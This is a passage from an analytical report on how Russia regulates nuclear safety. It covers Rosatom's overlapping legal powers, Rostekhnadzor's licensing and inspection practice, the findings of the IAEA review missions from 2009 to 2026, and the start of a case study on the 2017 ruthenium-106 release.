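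Rosatom therefore cannot grant or withdraw a civil licence, bring federal safety rules into force, or commission the expert review that precedes a licensing decision. It also cannot conduct the state supervision described in Article 24.1. Parliament has since revised that supervision. Business Magazine's *The Federation Council approved the law on state supervision* (2025) reports that the upper house approved a maximum of 10 working days for an inspection, where the 2022 text allowed 30.

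| Article | Position after December 2007 | Main changes since |
|---|---|---|
| 317-FZ, Article 2 | Defines Rosatom as a managing body that can issue binding rules | 2013: defines "federal nuclear organisations", the main weapons enterprises |
| 317-FZ, Article 4 | Sets aims for both development and safety | 2010: adds the nuclear icebreaker fleet |
| 317-FZ, Article 7 | Covers transport, the register of nuclear materials, defence licensing and recognition of operators | 2010: internal safety control, some building permits. 2013: licence checks and building supervision in weapons work. 2016: consent to decommissioning |
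| 317-FZ, Article 8 | Lets Rosatom write rules on accounting, transport certificates and guards | 2013: adds procedures for its state services and functions |
| 170-FZ, Article 20 | Names Rosatom among the managing bodies | 2016: adds the choice of lead scientific and design organisations |
| 170-FZ, Article 23 | Names Rosatom in the definition of safety regulation | Amended in 2011 and 2016, with Rosatom still in it |
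| 170-FZ, Article 34 | Requires a managing body to recognise an operator as fit | None by 2022 |
| 170-FZ, Article 45 | Lets foreign carriers licensed by federal bodies or Rosatom ship nuclear materials by sea or air | Untouched by the Rosatom amendments of 2010, 2013 and 2016 |

### Declaring an operator fit

An organisation needs two approvals before it can run a civil reactor. Under Article 34 of Law 170-FZ, a managing body must first recognise it as fit to operate, and Article 7 of Law 317-FZ gives this decision to Rosatom. It then needs licences from Rostekhnadzor for each stage, from siting and construction to operation and decommissioning.

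The first approval predates 2007, as Law 170-FZ already required a managing body to recognise the operator. Law 318-FZ, the companion to the Rosatom law, added that the government sets the procedure and conditions for recognition, and it made breaching them a listed violation, so on paper Rosatom had less discretion than its predecessor.

An operator needs Rosatom's recognition before Rostekhnadzor can license it, and Rostekhnadzor can still refuse the licence. A private company that wanted to run a nuclear power station would therefore need the approval of the corporation whose subsidiary runs all the existing ones. This protects Rosatom's market position more than it weakens safety.

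Rosatom also has a good reason to choose operators carefully. Under Article 35, an operator that loses its licence stays responsible for the site until it regains a licence or another operator takes over. If the operator cannot keep the site safe, Rosatom, as the managing body, must do so. This is sensible because a reactor needs cooling whoever holds the licence, but it means that Rostekhnadzor cannot remove Rosatom from a site by withdrawing a licence.

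### Internal safety control

The 2007 law already let Rosatom inspect its own companies in connection with managing the industry. In 2010, Law 305-FZ added clause 17.1 to Article 7, putting Rosatom in charge of control over "nuclear, radiation, technical and fire safety" at its companies' installations and storage sites. Article 25 of Law 170-FZ uses the same four adjectives to describe what the regulator supervises, so the two bodies appear to do the same job.

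The Russian word for Rostekhnadzor's activity is *nadzor*, or supervision, and the word for Rosatom's is *kontrol*. Ecolex's *Federal Law No. 305-FZ amending Federal Law No. 317-FZ on the State* (2010) translates *kontrol* as "control", which in English could describe either activity. The clause also omits the word "state", although Law 317-FZ describes Rosatom's checks on transport as "state control". This suggests that parliament had in mind an owner checking its own plants.

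Every nuclear operator should have internal safety checks. Article 35 of Law 170-FZ requires operators to set up their own safety control services where necessary and to report on safety to the regulator. A head office can also notice patterns that a single station would miss, such as the same valve failing at three sites. The 2010 amendment did not reduce Rostekhnadzor's powers or let Rosatom excuse a plant from the regulator's orders. Internal control would become a problem only if Rostekhnadzor inspected less because Rosatom was already inspecting.

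Rosatom also certifies workers mostly as an employer, issuing certificates to staff at its own companies under a procedure it has set since 2010. Rostekhnadzor separately issues the permits that Article 27 of Law 170-FZ requires for specialists on a government list. The health authorities need Rosatom's agreement on how to examine those specialists, which gives the employer some say in a public safety standard.

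Seven years before the amendments on closed cities, Law 305-FZ let Rosatom give its own companies permits to build nuclear facilities and bring them into use on land that the state could compulsorily acquire. Under the planning code, federal, regional or local authorities otherwise issue these permits. The permit does not replace a nuclear licence, and a federal body still supervises construction at civil sites. But the law removed an outside authority that might have delayed a project.

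In 2016, Law 74-FZ required Rosatom's consent to decommissioning decisions at its companies. An owner would normally make such decisions, and Rostekhnadzor still licenses the work.

### Packages and shipments

Law 317-FZ makes Rosatom the state's competent authority for nuclear and radiation safety in transport. This role includes checking, before a cask of spent fuel travels by train, that its design will keep it sealed in a crash or a fire.

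The applicant submits its documents to Rosatom, which organises an expert review. Since 2016 the law has required the applicant to pay for the review, under a procedure that Rosatom writes. If satisfied, Rosatom issues a certificate for the package design or the shipment and enters it in a register that it keeps. It then carries out state control of safety during transport. It also represents Russia in international bodies on the subject, and must prepare for transport accidents and deal with their consequences. The main exception is nuclear material already handed to the Defence Ministry inside weapons.

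Certifying packages is a regulator's power. Rosatom's companies make reactor fuel and manage spent fuel, so the corporation has a commercial interest in packages it certifies. It also certifies packages for organisations outside the group, as the law allows. Rosatom has the engineers for the work and would suffer if a cask leaked, but it also pays for any delay while a designer corrects a fault. In 2009, IAEA reviewers objected to Rosatom holding such powers.

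Rostekhnadzor still has some influence, because Article 26 of Law 170-FZ requires a licence to transport nuclear materials and to design or make equipment for nuclear sites. Gosatomnadzor used a licence against the Izhora plant's casks in 2000. But a licence covers a firm's work rather than the particular design or shipment that Rosatom certifies, so if Rosatom certified a weak design, Rostekhnadzor would have to act through the firm's licence.

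The 2007 addition to Article 45 fits poorly with this division. It refers to foreign carriers with licences from "federal executive bodies" or Rosatom, although Article 26 leaves civil licences to the safety regulators. The drafters may have meant only defence shipments, but the wording does not limit the clause to them.

### Accounting for nuclear materials

Nuclear accounting records how much uranium, plutonium and similar material each site holds, and where it moves, so that a loss or theft shows up as a discrepancy. Law 317-FZ puts Rosatom in charge of the state accounts and the national register. The accounts also cover radioactive substances and waste. Rosatom sets the accounting procedure, the report forms and the deadlines, within a system that the government designs.

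Rostekhnadzor supervises the accounting of nuclear materials and writes safety rules for it. The basic rules are in *NP 030 19* (2019), which Rostekhnadzor last amended in January 2025. Inspectors can therefore check a site's records against rules that Rosatom did not issue.

This division is reasonable, since somebody in the industry has to measure the material. The weak point is the national total, because Rosatom's companies report to Rosatom, which has reason to be embarrassed by a gap in the accounts, and Rostekhnadzor has to find any gap by inspection. Rosatom similarly runs a guard service for its sites and certifies the security equipment its companies use, while Rostekhnadzor supervises physical protection.

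### Waste, monitoring and emergencies

Rosatom's waste duties are mainly managerial. It draws up waste programmes, proposes to the government how Russia should collect, store and dispose of waste, and coordinates special programmes to clean up contaminated land. The law on managing radioactive waste lists Law 317-FZ among the acts that govern the field. Under Law 170-FZ, Rostekhnadzor, not Rosatom, licenses the construction and operation of waste stores and the closure of disposal sites. The government decides where to put stores of federal importance, but needs the region's agreement.

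Rosatom also monitors radiation around its own sites. In 2007 Law 317-FZ called this "state control", and Article 21 of Law 170-FZ now makes it part of a national monitoring system that another federal body coordinates. Regional governments may take part. Monitoring by the operator is normal and useful, but after a leak the nearest instruments may belong to the company responsible, in which case independent readings have to come from elsewhere in the system.

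Rosatom has more official authority over emergencies. It exercises "state control" over its companies' preparations for accidents and can write binding rules on preventing and handling emergencies at nuclear sites, in cooperation with the Emergencies Ministry. Any head office should check its plants' emergency plans, but writing the rules by which the state judges them is closer to regulation.

### Rosatom's part in writing safety rules

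Under Article 8 of Law 317-FZ, Rosatom's orders and instructions bind federal bodies, regional and local authorities, companies and individuals, which is an unusual power for a company. Rosatom must register and publish them as a ministry would. They cannot cover matters that the constitution or higher legislation reserves for other acts, so Rosatom should not be able to change Rostekhnadzor's powers by order.

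Article 10 also lets Rosatom take part in drafting the mandatory federal safety rules and requires its agreement "in the established procedure" before Rostekhnadzor approves them. Regulators should consult the industry, which knows whether a test is practicable. Requiring its agreement gives it more power, because it can then delay rules it dislikes. Article 10 does not settle whether Rostekhnadzor can approve a rule if Rosatom refuses, so the requirement's effect depends on the procedure and on how firmly the regulator insists.

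### Weapons plants and military reactors

Rosatom comes closest to regulating itself in defence work, which Law 170-FZ does not cover. Minatom had been able to license its own defence-related work since 2000, and Article 7 of Law 317-FZ put that arrangement into statute for Rosatom. The corporation licenses organisations that use nuclear or radioactive materials for defence, from the design and testing of a weapon or military reactor to its storage and dismantling. Parliament later made the power more formal:

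- In 2013 Law 188-FZ added checks on whether licence holders meet their conditions.
- In 2016 Law 74-FZ required the government to approve the licensing procedure. It also made Rosatom organise an expert review of each application, at the applicant's expense.

These steps resemble civil licensing, but the licensor, Rosatom, also controls the main applicants. The president can designate a state enterprise that makes warheads or military reactors as a "federal nuclear organisation" for a fixed term. Rosatom proposes the designation, and the defence and security authorities must agree to it. Under Law 188-FZ, Rosatom appoints and dismisses the heads of these enterprises, gives them binding tasks and approves their structure and maximum staff. The enterprises also need Rosatom's agreement to hire or dismiss their chief engineers. Rosatom conducts the state review of designs for new buildings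 at these enterprises and supervises construction.

If a reviewer at Rosatom thinks a warhead plant's ventilation is unsafe, refusing the licence could stop work that Rosatom has to deliver to the state, at a plant whose director Rosatom appointed. The reviewer may still refuse, but has no independent institution to turn to for support. The government can set the licensing procedure and the president can intervene, but both also want the weapons to be produced.

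Rosatom is at least separate from the defence companies outside its group, such as a shipyard that dismantles nuclear submarines. Its oversight fills the licensing gap that such yards faced in the 1990s. But Rosatom also develops and supports military reactors, so it may be judging how a yard handles equipment that Rosatom's own enterprises made.

Military units and the Defence Ministry's organisations do not need a licence from Rosatom. A body inside the ministry handles the upkeep, nuclear safety and protection of the arsenal. The president approves that body's statute and the rules for cooperation between Rosatom and the ministry. The ministry has good reason to check the weapons that Rosatom hands over, but much less reason to check whether a factory's drains are contaminating a river.

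The public can read the laws that set up this system, but can learn little about how it works. The articles that give Rosatom its defence powers do not require it to publish licences, refusals or inspection findings, and Article 9 of Law 317-FZ has Rosatom draw up a list of information to classify. Article 13 of Law 170-FZ lets citizens request safety information about civil sites, but not state secrets. These provisions therefore give the public no right to know whether Rosatom has ever refused a weapons plant a licence.

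### Who does what

| Function | Rostekhnadzor | Rosatom | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil licences | Issues and withdraws them | Recognises the operator as fit beforehand | Government sets both procedures |
| Civil safety rules | Approves them and brings them into force | Helps draft them and gives its agreement | Government sets the procedure for adopting them |
| Safety checks at civil sites | State supervision, orders and penalties | Internal control of its own companies | Sanitary authorities agree the protection zones |
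| Siting and construction | Licenses both and supervises building | Proposes sites and issues some building permits | Government decides, with regional agreement on the site |
| Packages and shipments | Licenses carriers and equipment makers | Certifies packages and shipments, and controls transport safety | Defence Ministry handles material inside weapons it has received |
| Nuclear material accounting | Issues basic rules and supervises | Keeps the state accounts and register | Government designs the system |
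| Radioactive waste | Licenses storage and disposal | Plans programmes and keeps the accounts | Government decides on federal sites |
| Radiation monitoring | Uses the data | Monitors around its own sites | Another federal body coordinates, and regions may take part |
| Emergency preparation | Receives operators' accident reports | Writes rules and checks its own companies | Emergencies Ministry cooperates with Rosatom |
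| Weapons and military reactors in industry | No role under Law 170-FZ | Licenses, inspects and supervises building at the main enterprises | Government sets the licensing procedure, and the president designates the main enterprises |
| Weapons and reactors in the armed forces | No role under Law 170-FZ | Helps the ministry maintain the arsenal | Defence Ministry oversees its own units |

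## How Rostekhnadzor licenses and inspects, and what IAEA reviews found

Rosenergoatom, Rosatom's power station subsidiary, needs a licence from Rostekhnadzor before it can operate a new reactor. The fullest public account of how Rostekhnadzor decides is the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Russian Federation* (2009), written by foreign regulators who spent two weeks questioning its staff in November 2009. Parliament has since changed who pays for the technical review and how long an inspection may last, but the main licensing steps were the same when reviewers returned in 2013.

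### From application to licence

In 2009, Rosenergoatom told Rostekhnadzor each year which applications it planned to submit, when it would submit them and when it expected an answer. In the plan for 2008, the expected time for reviewing a new plant averaged seven months, and the legal maximum was twelve. Deadlines protect applicants from indefinite delay, but they leave reviewers little time to study a serious fault found late in the review. The IAEA team recommended that the government remove the time limits.

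The main document in an application is the safety analysis report, in which the applicant explains how the plant would cope with equipment failures and accidents. The applicant also needed a health certificate from the Federal Medical and Biological Agency, which oversees radiation safety for nuclear workers and people living near the sites. Rosatom must already have recognised the applicant as fit to operate.

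Rostekhnadzor's specialists read the application but left the technical review to an expert organisation, normally SEC NRS. They gave it a "technical assignment", a set of questions about the plant. SEC NRS appointed a project manager and specialists, and could bring in other experts without Rostekhnadzor's approval. Its senior managers approved the finished report and sent it to Rostekhnadzor, and could also send a copy directly to the applicant.

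Rostekhnadzor then checked that the report covered every question and stated clear conclusions. The IAEA team saw no sign that Rostekhnadzor evaluated those conclusions itself, although under IAEA standards regulators should not rely solely on their consultants. The team considered SEC NRS competent, and relying on it is much safer than trusting the applicant's own calculations. Still, the official who signed a licence might not have been able to explain why the reactor's emergency cooling was good enough. The technical assignment added to the problem by referring reviewers to the applicable laws and rules in general, without naming the requirements the plant had to meet.

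Rostekhnadzor's headquarters or one of its regional offices issued each licence, and only a court could overturn the decision. In 2008 the service granted 1,610 licences and refused 26, or about 1.6 per cent. This low refusal rate is weak evidence about reactor licensing, because more than 500 of the licences evidently went to users of radioactive sources and about 400 to designers, manufacturers and reviewing firms. Applicants may also correct or withdraw a weak application before a formal refusal.

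The number of licences is more worrying than the refusal rate, because Rostekhnadzor had about 85 people at headquarters for all its nuclear licensing and supervision. The IAEA team doubted that they could systematically assess so many technical reviews.

### Conditions, managers and licence periods

An order of October 2008 barred officials from putting any condition in a licence that was not already in the regulations. This gave licence holders some protection from arbitrary demands, but such an order also makes it hard for an official to demand extra checks on, for example, one ageing tank. The IAEA team read several licences for sites with radioactive sources and found that they described the equipment but contained no requirements specific to the site.

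Rostekhnadzor also licensed the managers and senior engineers of power stations. Each candidate answered ten questions drawn at random from a question bank and had to score at least 80 per cent. The IAEA team praised the practice. Ten questions is a short exam for someone in charge of a reactor, though the examiners could add more.

Licences for power stations and research reactors ran for defined periods. For plants that make or reprocess fuel, Rostekhnadzor often negotiated the period with the licence holder, without written criteria for choosing it. These periods ranged from three years to unlimited, or one year in exceptional cases. Short licences give the regulator regular opportunities to demand improvements, as happened with Mayak in 2002, and these are lost when a licence is unlimited. Parliament later reduced this risk by requiring a safety assessment of nuclear facilities every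 ten years.

### Who pays the reviewers

In the late 1990s applicants paid for expert reviews. By 2009 Rostekhnadzor was paying for reviews of power stations and other highly hazardous sites from its own budget. It estimated the hours of work, held tenders twice a year and signed a state contract with the winner. If its money ran out, it asked the licence holder to pay SEC NRS. The IAEA team thought budget funding had helped protect the quality of reviews and Rostekhnadzor's control over them, and it asked the government to put adequate financing into law.

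The government made applicants pay for reviews again. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the Russian Federation* (2013), applicants now paid the full cost and, depending on the hazard, chose a reviewer from organisations that Rostekhnadzor had licensed. Rostekhnadzor still set the terms of the review and examined the results before making its decision. The follow-up team was satisfied that this arrangement provided enough money and preserved the regulator's authority.

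This was too generous for the less hazardous sites. An applicant who can choose a reviewer may choose a lenient one, and the reviewer may want the next contract. In 2009 the IAEA team had already warned that, among the 45 licensed service organisations, one firm could review another's licence application and later hire that firm to review its own.

Power stations are better protected against lenient reviews because the regulator's own technical support organisations must review them. Rosenergoatom pays for these reviews but cannot look for a more lenient reviewer.

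### Inspection and Law 294-FZ

In 2009 Rostekhnadzor had about 1,130 nuclear supervision staff in 67 site offices. Inspectors who find a breach can order the operator to correct it or start proceedings for a penalty, and the service can suspend or revoke the licence. Fines for breaking nuclear rules were tiny in Gosatomnadzor's time, and after 2009 parliament increased the administrative liability for breaches.

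Inspectors based at a station work beside the same engineers for years, and the 2009 IAEA team asked Rostekhnadzor to develop a programme to keep them objective and fully independent. The team also found that Rostekhnadzor did not track, across all its work, whether each nuclear site had completed the actions required of it, and had no software for doing so. Staff reviewing a plant's licence might therefore not know whether the plant had made a repair that an inspector had ordered.

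Law 294-FZ of 26 December 2008, intended to protect ordinary businesses from excessive official checks, threatened to weaken nuclear inspection further. It generally allowed one scheduled inspection of a firm every three years, lasting no more than 20 working days. These limits may suit an ordinary business, but a reactor's condition can change within days.

The IAEA team called frequent and timely inspections essential and recommended that the government lift the restrictions for nuclear regulators. The team stated that its conclusions were based on the assumption that parliament would remove the law's harmful effect on nuclear regulation.

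Parliament changed the law before the IAEA reviewers returned, and by 2013 the law allowed unscheduled inspections on listed grounds and permanent state supervision at specified nuclear sites. The follow-up team checked the documents and practice in the field, and considered the matter closed.

Some time limits on inspections remained, and the law on state supervision that the upper house approved in 2025 cut the maximum from 30 working days to ten. The cut may matter little at power stations with resident inspectors, who see the site every day, but elsewhere a formal inspection may be the only close look inspectors get for a long time.

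### The mission of 2009

| | 2009 | 2013 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16 to 27 November | 11 to 19 November | 25 October to 6 November |
| Leader | Jukka Laaksonen, Finland | Ramzi Jammal, Canada | Faizan Mansoor, Pakistan |
| Team | 18 regulators from 15 countries and four IAEA staff | 10 regulators from nine countries and five IAEA staff | 26 experts, from 17 countries and the IAEA |
| Site visits | Five nuclear sites, including Kalinin power station and Mayak | Novovoronezh power station | Five working sites |
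| Purpose | Full review | Follow-up, with emergency planning and the lessons of Fukushima | New full review |

The 2009 team concluded that Rostekhnadzor and the environment ministry above it were independent in their regulatory decisions. Rostekhnadzor could decide its own structure and how to spend its budget, and only the prime minister could dismiss its head. The team also noted that the minister had quickly approved a reorganisation that Rostekhnadzor had proposed.

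Most of this evidence concerns legal powers, and the quick approval shows that the minister helped once. In its discussion of independence, the team cited no decision that had cost the industry money. A year earlier, Rostekhnadzor officials had privately told the American embassy that they had not tested the limits of their authority under the ministry.

The team was more critical of Rosatom's position. It objected that Articles 23 and 45 of Law 170-FZ and Articles 2, 4 and 8 of Law 317-FZ listed Rosatom as a safety regulator, although the corporation played a large part in promoting and using nuclear energy. It also found that Rosatom held the main regulatory functions for transport while also being one of Russia's main nuclear operators. The team wrote that this could lead to a conflict of interest and did not comply with the IAEA's requirement. It recommended considering how to distribute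 package and shipment approvals among independent federal bodies.

Russian officials replied that a change to remove the articles was "already in progress", but that change did not remove Rosatom from Article 23. The team had covered legislation in a broad recommendation that did not mention these articles. In 2013 the reviewers closed the part on legislation because of progress on other laws, although Article 23 still named Rosatom. It still did in 2022, and Rosatom still certifies packages.

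Five authorities besides Rosatom shared the regulation of nuclear and radiation safety. The IAEA team thought a single authority would generally be more effective, and suggested that the existing ones carry out joint inspections. It also found that the ministry, which had taken over writing nuclear rules from Rostekhnadzor in 2008, had only six posts in its nuclear safety division and had filled three. Two recruitment competitions had failed to find enough qualified people. The three specialists had to rely for help on SEC NRS and on Rostekhnadzor, which had a large nuclear staff.

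Rostekhnadzor also had little public presence. It attended none of the four public hearings on new nuclear power stations that Russia held in the year before the mission. The 2004 merger had a small but visible effect on the service's website, where reviewers found nuclear information "lost among the industrial and ecological safety issues".

At Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, operators inject liquid radioactive waste deep underground. IAEA reviewers looked briefly at the site's safety report and could not find a clear justification for the practice. Ten years earlier, Gosatomnadzor's chairman, Yuri Vishnevsky, had already demanded additional justification for putting waste underground. In 2013 the IAEA team still wanted Rostekhnadzor to revise the licence conditions on the safety of liquid waste disposal.

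### Pay and recruitment

The 2009 reviewers worried that Rostekhnadzor was losing its experienced staff. Many were close to retirement, others were leaving, and the nuclear industry paid better. In 2008 staff turnover was 40 per cent at headquarters and 15 per cent in the regional offices. These figures cover the whole service, including its coal and gas inspectors, and mostly reflect staff cuts. Rostekhnadzor said the number of nuclear staff had grown but did not give the reviewers a figure.

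New inspectors trained under senior colleagues for three months. The reviewers thought this was enough only for people who already had nuclear experience, and most such people in Russia work for Rosatom's companies. Rostekhnadzor borrowed inspectors from its industrial side to cover the construction of new reactors. They could presumably judge cranes and concrete well but were less likely to spot a fault in a reactor's control system.

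Rostekhnadzor later proposed that the government raise inspectors' salaries, but the finance and labour ministries refused, the IAEA reported in 2013. A government rule also set higher pay for headquarters staff in Moscow than for regional staff, who worked closest to the reactors. The follow-up team compared this with Canada, Finland, France, Slovakia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States, where regulators kept pay competitive with the industry's and paid the same at headquarters and in the regions.

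The 2013 team left the recommendation on staff funding open and called it a key issue. Paying about 1,200 people better would have cost very little compared with a programme of new reactors. The ministries may have feared that other inspectorates would ask for the same, which is a drawback of putting nuclear specialists in a service of more than 11,000 people.

### What had changed by 2013

The follow-up team judged that Russia had fully dealt with 10 of the 25 recommendations and 17 of the 34 suggestions from 2009. It closed another eight recommendations and six suggestions because it saw progress and was confident that Russia would finish the work. These included the item on legislation, which the team closed before Russia had passed laws on decommissioning and spent fuel. Seven recommendations and 11 suggestions remained open.

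The largest change was Rostekhnadzor's move out of the environment ministry in 2010. The IAEA's press release (2013) listed the service's greater authority and independence among its main observations and included Jammal's description of Rostekhnadzor as an effective independent regulator. The full report more precisely describes it as effectively independent of "other federal executive authorities", which do not include Rosatom. The finding therefore shows that the regulator was not subordinate to any ministry, which was an improvement, but it does not establish how well the regulator could resist a state corporation with the president's support.

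The team's summary did not list Rosatom's role in transport among the main areas for improvement. The team praised Rostekhnadzor for revising Russia's transport rules in parallel with the IAEA's own, but these rules do not remove Rosatom's interest in the packages it certifies.

The reviewers also examined how Rostekhnadzor responded to the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. They found that it had reacted quickly, and that Russia had reassessed the safety of its nuclear power stations and research reactors. Russia had not reassessed other fuel cycle facilities, such as reprocessing plants, and the reviewers asked it to do so.

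The team also argued that a major nuclear exporter like Russia must make sure the buyer has a competent regulator, because poor supervision can undermine even a sound design. It wanted Rostekhnadzor to have the authority, money and staff to help such countries. This is good advice for countries like Turkey and Bangladesh, which are starting their first nuclear power stations with Russian reactors. It also draws Rostekhnadzor closer to Rosatom's export business, since a buyer with trained inspectors can license its Russian reactor sooner.

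### The mission of 2026

The IAEA encourages a country to invite a follow-up two to four years after its first review. Russia did so, then went 13 years without another mission. Rostekhnadzor's chairman, Alexander Trembitsky, discussed hosting one with the IAEA in September 2025, according to *Rostekhnadzor delegation holds talks with IAEA Deputy Director General* (2025). Rostekhnadzor later described the mission as "full-scale". The mission's programme covered 11 subjects, including rule-writing, licensing and expert review of safety cases.

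The trade news site RusCable (2026) lists team members from China, India, Pakistan, Egypt, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland, Hungary, Bulgaria, Serbia, Armenia and Qatar. Of these, only China, Hungary and Switzerland had also sent regulators in 2009. The United States, Canada, France, Germany, Finland and Ukraine had all taken part in 2009 but were not on this team.

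Five of the 17 countries (China, Egypt, Hungary, India and Turkey) have contracts for new Rosatom reactors. Their regulators have a strong interest in knowing whether Russian oversight is sound, and some know the designs well. But their governments also depend on Rosatom to finish expensive projects, and a harsh report on Russian regulation would raise awkward questions at home. The choice of reviewers therefore gives readers less reassurance than a team with more members from countries without such contracts would have, though it does not show that anyone softened a finding.

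Karine Herviou, who heads nuclear safety at the IAEA, spoke by video at the closing press conference on 6 November. RIA Novosti quoted her in Russian as saying the mission had established that Russia met IAEA safety standards at "a fairly high level". The RIA Novosti headline omitted "fairly" and reported her as saying that Russia ensured the safety of its nuclear sites at a high level. The mission had assessed the system of regulation, not the condition of each site.

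The team identified five good practices and gave Rostekhnadzor recommendations, according to the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026). According to press summaries, the team praised the regulator and gave advice on coordination, staffing and inspector training, all of which the 2009 team had also raised. If the full report confirms the summaries, these problems have lasted 17 years in some form, even though Rostekhnadzor left the environment ministry in 2010.

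The full report had not appeared by late November 2026, but this was no sign of secrecy, since such reports can take months. Lithuania had a mission in the second half of May 2026, and its regulator, VATESI, announced the report on 20 July (*Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, 2026). After the 2013 mission to Russia, the IAEA expected to deliver its final report in about three months, and Rostekhnadzor promised to publish it. The full 2026 report will show whether the team returned to Rosatom's place in the two laws and its certification of packages.

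### How much an invited review can show

Before an IRRS mission, the host government agrees with the IAEA on the subjects to be reviewed, and its officials assess their own system against the agency's standards. Russian officials worked on their self-assessment from January 2009, discussed sample answers with the IAEA at a workshop in April, and sent the agency the results and a draft action plan in September. The reviewers who came to Moscow therefore worked partly from a list of problems that Russian officials had chosen to report.

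A self-assessment can still be useful, especially to a regulator that wants its government to act. In its action plan, Rostekhnadzor called for exemption from the limits on inspections, and the foreign reviewers' support must have helped its case. The reviewers could also contradict Rostekhnadzor, which claimed in its self-assessment that its structure and size matched its duties. But staff told them in interviews that low pay made it hard to recruit.

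The missions left out important parts of Russia's nuclear oversight. They compared civil regulation with civil standards, so they did not cover weapons plants or naval reactors. The 2009 team visited Mayak, which does both civil and defence work, but could review only the work that Rostekhnadzor regulates. The team also drew no specific conclusions about the three authorities other than Rostekhnadzor and its ministry, and did not cover emergency planning, which the follow-up team added in 2013.

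IAEA reviewers spend a week or two in the country, which is long enough to find a missing procedure or an empty post. They can check whether a regulator has the power to refuse a licence, but are unlikely to be present when it must decide whether to delay a reactor that the president wants to open. The IAEA warns against using the number of recommendations in a review to judge a regulator or compare countries.

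Seven of the ten foreign regulators on the 2013 team, including Jammal, had been on the 2009 team. They knew the Russian system and could tell whether it had improved, but they were also judging the results of their own advice.

In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, chose Alexei Ferapontov, Rostekhnadzor's deputy head, as one of his deputies. Ferapontov was Rostekhnadzor's acting head during the 2013 mission. Kommersant reports that he joined the service, evidently one of its predecessors, in 2003, after senior jobs at two large Russian insurance companies. Grossi recommended him to the IAEA's board as an expert in nuclear safety and security.

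He is due to take up his new post, which covers nuclear energy, in early 2027. He will not be in charge of the safety department, which Herviou heads, if it reviews his former service again. Grossi reportedly proposed him for the post on 16 November, ten days after the mission ended, but there is no public evidence that the appointment affected the mission's findings.

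## Oversight in practice: ruthenium-106, Nyonoksa and Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA missions examined Rostekhnadzor's powers and procedures, but unexpected events test a regulator harder than planned reviews do. In autumn 2017 laboratories across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106 that probably came from a Rosatom plant. In August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa naval test range killed five Rosatom employees. Since 2022 Rosatom has run the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, which Russian troops seized, and Rostekhnadzor has begun to license it.

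| | Ruthenium-106, 2017 | Nyonoksa, 2019 | Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the information | Mayak had the plant's records, and the weather service had air samples | Rosatom and the Defence Ministry | Rosatom's operating company, with IAEA staff on site |
| Who had jurisdiction | Rostekhnadzor, over Mayak's civil work | The Defence Ministry and Rosatom | Ukraine and Russia both claim it, but Ukraine's regulator has no access |
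| Who investigated | Rostekhnadzor, a Rosatom panel and an international commission | A state commission | Rostekhnadzor inspects and the IAEA monitors |
| What they published | Denials and short findings that named no source | Statements that changed over several weeks | Licence announcements and IAEA updates |
| What mainly weakened oversight | Rosatom's combined roles, and secrecy | Military secrecy | War |

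### The ordinary record of the power stations

The everyday record of Russia's civil reactors is much calmer. Each country rates its own nuclear events on an international scale from 0 (no safety significance) to 7 (a disaster like Chernobyl). Rosatom's annual reports have regularly claimed that no event at its power stations reached level 2, but this record depends on how accurately Russia reports and rates its events.

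Unplanned shutdowns are harder to hide, because the grid loses power. In July 2019 a short circuit in a transformer disconnected three of the four units at the Kalinin station. In July 2024 a unit at the Rostov station shut down during a heatwave, and parts of southern Russia had blackouts. Officials reported normal radiation levels both times. A protection system is supposed to stop a unit when equipment fails, so a shutdown alone is not a sign of danger, but frequent shutdowns can be a sign of poor maintenance.

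The IAEA also sends missions to review whether operators run their stations and companies in line with IAEA safety standards. In October 2021 a team of three spent five days checking what Rosenergoatom had done about the findings of a 2018 review. The IAEA (2021) reported that the company had improved its internal oversight, monitoring of maintenance and analysis of minor events. Two findings remained open. Managers still had to do more to eliminate severe injuries and deaths, and ten years after the Fukushima accident the company had not finished improving its guidelines for managing severe accidents.

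In January 2025 another team reviewed two of the four working units at Novovoronezh. According to the IAEA (2025), it found the staff knowledgeable and professional. It praised a display that shows control room operators whether hydrogen inside the containment building could ignite during a severe accident. It also suggested better maintenance, more consistent use of methods to prevent human error, and better reporting of equipment defects. The maintenance suggestion has become more important since, because Likhachev said in 2026 that he expected electricity output to rise partly through fewer repairs.

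The station's director called the visit a "comprehensive inspection", but the IAEA states that such a mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor a full assessment of a plant's safety. Of the five countries that sent experts, Belarus, China and Iran have reactors that Rosatom built. These ties make the mission less reassuring, as with the 2026 review of Rostekhnadzor.

The reviews and the shutdown record give a fairly good picture of the power stations but contain little information about plants that process fuel. A reprocessing plant supplies no electricity, so no customer notices when something goes wrong, and outsiders depend far more on what its managers report.

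### The ruthenium cloud

Ruthenium-106 forms in reactor fuel and has a half-life of about a year. European laboratories do not normally find it in the air. On 2 October 2017 an Italian laboratory told an informal network of colleagues abroad that it had detected the isotope in Milan. Reports from the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway followed the same day.

*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,100 air measurements and about 200 fallout measurements from roughly 330 places. The highest air reading was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, at Zimnicea in southern Romania. At that level, one ruthenium atom decays about every six seconds in each cubic metre of air, which is harmless.

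Even so, the original release must have been large, because the isotope had spread across a continent. Masson and colleagues put it at about 250 terabecquerels, and an international commission had estimated about 100 terabecquerels in January 2018. Even the lower figure would be nearly 200 times the ruthenium-106 release from the 1993 explosion at the Tomsk-7 reprocessing plant in Siberia, which was about half a terabecquerel.

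### The case for Mayak

Wind patterns suggested that the ruthenium came from the southern Urals, where the Mayak complex stands. Masson and colleagues traced back the air that reached Zimnicea on 30 September, and two of the paths passed very close to Mayak. If Mayak was the source, the release happened between the evening of 25 September and noon the next day. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* also found the southern Urals to be the most likely origin, using a dispersion model to work back from the readings.

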